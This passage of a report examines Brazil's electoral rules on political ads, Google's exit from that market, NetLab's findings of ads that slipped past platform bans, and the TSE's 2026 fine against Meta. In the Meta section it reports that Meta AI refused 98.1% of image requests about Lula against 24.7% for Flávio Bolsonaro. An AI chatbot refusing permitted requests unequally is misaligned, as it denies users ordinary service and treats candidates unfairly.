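The short-video app Kwai also kept working with the court. TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento nº 28/2024* (2024) records Kwai's cooperation against disinformation, but that cooperation is not evidence that Kwai sold political ads.

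### The comparison with the EU

Google was much more forthcoming about Europe. Kroeber-Riel gave three reasons for leaving before the EU's political-ads regulation took effect in October 2025:

- The definition of political advertising could cover such a wide range of issues that Google would struggle to identify the ads reliably.
- Google lacked reliable data on local, regional and national elections across the 27 member states.
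- Key technical guidance might arrive only months before the rules applied.

The complaint about the definition also fits Brazil, where the court's list includes every bill and government proposal. The complaint about election data does not, because the TSE heads a single national system that organises elections at every level. Guidance came late in both places, but the timetables were very different. The EU adopted its regulation in March 2024, about 19 months before it applied, and Google still stopped political ads there. This makes it less likely that a longer deadline alone would have kept Google selling political ads in Brazil.

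According to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025), Meta also decided to end political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU from October 2025, citing operational challenges and legal uncertainty. Meta accepted Brazil's rules but not the EU's, which also restrict the personal data advertisers can use for targeting. Google rejected both sets of rules, which suggests that it was less willing than Meta to accept regulation to keep this business.

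### A lawful exit or a way around transparency?

Google continued to cooperate with the TSE after it halted political ads. In August 2024 the company and the court signed a memorandum covering training for electoral staff, help for voters looking for official information and a channel for complaints about content, which Google would assess under its own policies, separately from court orders (TSE, 2024). The memorandum contains no commitment on political ads. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced a new partnership in July 2026 with similar aims: promoting official apps, training, digital protection and a complaints channel.

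These agreements make it hard to portray the ban as a break with the court. Article 27-A also supports Google's right to leave, because it imposes duties on platforms that provide political boosting but does not require any platform to provide it. The communication-rights group DiraCom even asked the TSE to prohibit paid political boosting on all platforms before the 2026 election, according to Imenes (2026) in *Redes sociais*.

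But a lawful withdrawal can still do harm. A column in Congresso em Foco (2024) argued that the ban would badly hurt newcomers, such as first-time candidates for a town council. Kroeber-Riel similarly wrote that affordable digital ads are particularly valuable to smaller campaigns. Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* objected to the European withdrawal on broader grounds, warning that it would restrict citizens' access to diverse political discourse online.

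Whether it is fair to accuse Google of avoiding transparency depends mainly on whether its ban on political ads works. If Google carries no political ads, it has no current ads to disclose, and the public loses an advertising channel but no information about who is paying for influence there. The worst outcome for the public is that political ads keep running without the record that Article 27-A was supposed to guarantee.

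Google's 2026 plan cited a search of the political section of its Transparency Center as evidence that the ban was working. The search, which covered 1 May 2024 to 31 July 2026, returned no Brazilian ads. But it could find only ads that Google had classified as political, so it would miss any that ran because Google failed to recognise them. This gap is serious because NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that Google had carried prohibited election ads, as reported in Bahia Notícias' *Google descumpre regras do TSE e veicula propaganda eleitoral proibida*.

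## What happened in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Google's ban works only if Google recognises political ads. NetLab began testing this within weeks. By early June 2024 it had identified seven advertisers running political-electoral content on Google after the TSE's deadline, according to an O Globo report summarised in *After banning political ads, Google will prioritize information from the TSE* (Campos da Silva, 2024). NetLab concluded that Google "has not been consistent or efficient" in applying its policies.

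Seven advertisers is not many for a company of Google's size, but NetLab had no reliable way to find out how many there were.

### Looking for banned ads in 2024

In July 2024 NetLab published a technical note on Google's Ads Transparency Center, the company's public database of ads. Erick Dau (2024) explains in *Google Reduces Transparency of Political Ads in Brazil and Disobeys TSE Resolution* that the main complaint was the lack of a keyword search. Without one, researchers cannot test a ban on political ads by searching every ad for words such as "vote" or "mayor", a method that others could repeat.

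*Advertising Transparency Index on Social Media Platforms* (Santini, Salles and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database's political data for Brazil stop at the end of April 2024, and that users can find later ads only by searching for the name under which the advertiser registered. If a marketing agency bought ads for a candidate, they would appear under the agency's name, and a researcher who had never heard of the agency would probably miss them.

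This makes the empty search result that Google cited in its 2026 compliance plan even weaker evidence. If the political section stopped taking Brazilian ads at the end of April 2024, the search would have come back empty regardless of which ads Google was running. The seven advertisers NetLab found ran their ads during the period that search covered.

The index scores eight platforms out of 100 on the ad data they offer in Brazil. Meta came first with 49.8, ahead of Telegram (22.8), LinkedIn (18.3) and Google (8.2). X, TikTok, Kwai and Pinterest scored zero. Meta, the largest company that kept selling political ads, apparently fell short of the repository rule too, because it gave spending and reach only in broad ranges, while Article 27-A requires exact amounts.

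Google runs a fuller and more current ad repository in the EU, and Santini and colleagues infer that its absence from Brazil is a political choice, not a technical limit. According to NetLab, both Google and Kwai claimed that the Brazilian requirements were technically impossible. The EU comparison is a fair reply but an incomplete one, because the Brazilian rule demands more than the EU's Digital Services Act. Kwai later changed course, and by 2026 it and Meta were the only platforms that had accepted the TSE's terms, according to Bahia Notícias.

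LinkedIn also bans political ads, but its public repository covers every ad from the previous year and allows keyword searches, so NetLab could run the test it could not run on Google. NetLab UFRJ's *Political Ads on Linkedin During the 2024 Municipal Elections* (2025) analysed 273 ads that mentioned political or electoral terms and ran between 1 May and 7 October 2024. It classified 87 (31.9%) as political-electoral under the TSE's definition, and these referred to elected office-holders, bills or public policies. It also counted 40 ads mentioning appointed officials, such as ministers.

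The 31.9% is a share of ads that already contained political words, so it doesn't measure how much of LinkedIn's advertising is political. An ad can also mention a bill without being campaign propaganda. The study is good evidence that a ban using the TSE's broad definition is hard to enforce, but much weaker evidence that candidates were using LinkedIn to get around the rules.

In *Eleições 2024*, a presentation for the electoral courts, TikTok said that it prohibited ads from parties and candidates and any ad referring to an election. NetLab nevertheless found 108 paid ads on the platform promoting Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo. They ran between 1 May and 16 September 2024 and drew more than a million views. *More than a hundred pro-Marçal ads circulated on TikTok* (Campos da Silva, 2024) reports that the ads repeated Marçal's promises of money to followers who shared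 clips of him, and that some explicitly asked for votes. In late August, an electoral court had suspended his social media profiles because paying for such clips might be an abuse of economic power. Marçal denied that he or his companies were paying.

TikTok replied that it had removed all the ads and that "most" had run only outside Brazil. The ads were in Portuguese, and the accounts that bought them were registered in Brazil and eleven European countries, according to Campos da Silva. TikTok's claim about where they ran is hard to check. The company offered no ad library in Brazil, so NetLab searched the libraries that EU law requires it to provide in EU countries. Those libraries would include ads shown in Europe, but an ad shown only in Brazil might not have appeared in any library.

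The TSE's 2026 amendments address this kind of scheme. They prohibit paying people or companies to publish political-electoral content on their own profiles, a change that several civil society groups had proposed, according to ARTIGO 19 (2026).

NetLab UFRJ argued in *Integridade eleitoral e as falhas na governança das plataformas digitais*, a June 2026 presentation held by the Senate, that the bans had created a "parallel market" in political advertising. A candidate who respects a ban loses access to the platform's ads, while a rival who passes as an ordinary advertiser can keep buying them with no public record of the spending.

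### Google ads in the 2026 campaign

NetLab studied Google again for the 2026 general election, this time also using the campaign spending that candidates must declare to the Electoral Justice. Folha de S.Paulo obtained the study, and Bahia Notícias carried Folha's report on 5 December 2026.

At least 23 candidates declared spending a total of R$54,654.51 on Google ads. NetLab found ads from only four of them in the Transparency Center. It also searched the center between 16 August and 22 October for advertisers whose names contained election-related terms, and found two that did not appear in the candidates' accounts.

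The mismatch runs in both directions, and NetLab cautions that it cannot confirm whether the declared spending matches the ads that ran. The 19 candidates may be missing because an agency bought the ads under another name, Google's database omitted them, or a candidate entered some other Google service as advertising. The total could also be too low, because candidates who knew about the ban had a reason not to declare their purchases, and searching advertisers' names for election words finds only those who didn't try to hide.

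The declared spending averages about R$2,400 per candidate. This is better evidence that small campaigns could still get ads through than that Google quietly kept a large political ad business.

Some ads also ran when all paid election propaganda online was illegal. Google's records show that two ads for a Workers' Party candidate for state deputy in Goiás ran on 2 and 3 October, and that one of them also ran on 4 October, election day. NetLab found a third possible case, a video for a candidate in São Paulo last shown on 2 October, but could not confirm that it was electoral because the file would not play.

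The ad on voting day shows a practical drawback of the ban. In 2022 Google could pause all its election ads before the vote because it knew which ones they were. In 2026 it officially had no election ads, so a campaign ad that had passed as something else would also escape any automatic pause.

Google replied that it had prohibited political-electoral ads in Brazil since 2024, strictly barred fraud and misrepresentation, and acted immediately to remove content and suspend accounts when it identified a violation. Google's reply doesn't address the ads it fails to identify, which are NetLab's main point.

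### The compliance plans

For 2026, the TSE could also supervise platforms through compliance plans, in which a platform explains how it meets its duties. Article 125-B of the court's propaganda rules provides for these plans. The court set out the details in *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), an ordinance published in the official gazette on 29 July, less than three weeks before the campaign opened.

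Under the ordinance, a plan must help prevent and reduce risks to the integrity of the election. It must also allow independent measurement of how far the platform has met its duties of diligence, and give the public enough information to follow its execution and results. Platforms may withhold data that would compromise the security or effectiveness of their measures. The TSE requires more or less detail depending on factors that include the platform's size.

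Google's withdrawal from political ads exempted it from the repository rule, but it still filed a plan, since that duty is not limited to platforms that sell such ads. The plan covers much more than advertising, including Google's channels for reporting content, its periodic transparency reports and the use of its AI model Gemini in Search.

On ads, though, the plan seems to fall short of the ordinance's own standard, because nobody can measure how well the ban works from an empty search result. People could test it if Google offered a keyword search across all Brazilian ads or regularly published how many political ads it had rejected or removed.

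### The case against Meta

The most prominent enforcement case of 2026 concerned Meta, which had continued to sell political ads. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was seeking re-election and faced Flávio Bolsonaro in the runoff. Lula's coalition, Brasil Pronto pra Mais, complained to the TSE that Meta was selectively restricting the reach of posts by the campaign and its allies. It also accused the company of breaching its duties on ads, fake profiles, AI-made content and AI tools.

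In October the rapporteur, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, ordered Meta to stop restricting the reach of candidates' posts and set a fine of R$500,000 for each day it disobeyed, as Maia (2026) reported in *Bellizze, do TSE, proíbe Meta de restringir alcance de posts de candidatos*. The full court confirmed the injunction and, in *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), set out its seventeen orders, which applied until the end of the runoff.

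Some orders required Meta to stop practices such as reducing the distribution of political content outside the exceptions in the rules, or running election ads for buyers who had no right to place them. Others required it to repair damage, for example by lifting mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's ad account. Meta also had to report on its actions. The table gives the court's assessment of the main orders.

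| Outcome | What Meta had to do |
|---|---|
| Done | Limit exclusion from recommendations to official profiles; lift the mistaken restrictions on the ad account; deliver boosting that the campaign had bought but not received; check the labels on 1,204 posts |
| Done late | Suspend ads from unauthorised buyers; finish investigating 255 profiles suspected of being fake; supply information on third parties' accounts |
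| Done in part | Stop reducing the reach of political content; give restrictions on campaigns' ad accounts a human review; report on each suspended ad; switch off boosting before the vote; fix the labelling of AI-made content; apply the same criteria to both candidates in Meta AI; report on the complaint channels; supply technical data on reach |
| Not done | Report within 48 hours on the steps it had actually taken |

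Many of the partial failures arose because Meta did not prove that it had complied. It offered only general assurances of equal treatment on reach, and about a fifth of the entries in its report on suspended ads were incomplete. Meta's own data showed that, before corrections, its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1% of those relating to Lula, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. This gap was clearly unequal treatment, although a badly designed filter could have caused it as easily as a deliberate choice.

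On 10 November 2026 the full court unanimously adopted Bellizze's vote and fined Meta R$7.5 million, made up of R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six. Bellizze based the amount on Meta's delay, incomplete compliance and lack of transparency, including reports in English and aggregated data that the court could not easily check. He rejected the coalition's requests for a R$10 million fine and a finding of contempt. The money goes to the fund that finances political parties, not to Lula's party, as Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) reported.

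The court did not find that Meta had intended to help Flávio Bolsonaro. The coalition had used a fast procedure with no room for expert evidence, and Bellizze said that a finding of intent would need robust proof from a more suitable proceeding. Meta called the accusation "false and unfounded". It argued that outside studies alleging bias did not account for repeat views of the same videos or differences between the campaigns' digital strategies, according to Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*. Richter adds that the TSE will keep investigating, with no date for a final decision. Outsiders will struggle to assess the result because the court kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret, even from the coalition.

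The TSE based its orders on the duty of care in Article 9-D and fined Meta for disobeying them, so the case did not test joint liability under Article 9-E for leaving unlawful posts online. Courts have traditionally issued an order and then penalized disobedience, and the TSE could have done the same before 2024. This may help explain why the decision was unanimous. Two of the judges, André Mendonça and Nunes Marques, had dissented when the STF weakened the court-order rule in Article 19, but they did not need to revisit that question to punish a company for ignoring an order.

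The TSE's order was new because it used Article 9-D, which mainly concerns falsehoods that threaten the electoral process, to require equal distribution of two candidates' posts. This broad reading gives the duty of care practical force that the text alone did not have, and it moves the court from judging individual posts to supervising recommendation systems.

### A rule without a penalty

Rose Marie Santini, NetLab's director, told Folha that the transparency rules provide no punishment because they come from a TSE resolution and not an electoral statute. She said the outcome depends on the individual judge and the court had "no appetite" for imposing the rules, as Bahia Notícias reported.

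She is right that Article 27-A contains no fine, and exclusion from the campaign ad market has no effect on a company that has already left it. Her remark about the court's appetite is harder to reconcile with the Meta judgment less than a month earlier, which imposed a R$7.5 million fine partly for poor disclosure.

The Meta case suggests that a party could get around the missing penalty by asking the TSE to order Google to disclose who paid for particular ads. The court could then fine Google for each day it refused. But someone would have to bring the case quickly. Lula's campaign had lawyers and money, and a presidential runoff was at stake. Few people would go to court over a R$2,400 purchase by a state assembly candidate, especially when they can't find the ad.

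Several of the orders against Meta arose from its political ad business: the restricted account, the undelivered boosting, the unauthorised buyers and the switch-off before the vote. Google faced much less risk of such claims because it stayed out of that business.

Santini wants Congress to pass a law setting minimum transparency rules. The law could include the penalties that the TSE has no power to create. Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, set up a working group to discuss a bill with that aim, but the group had not met by early December 2026.
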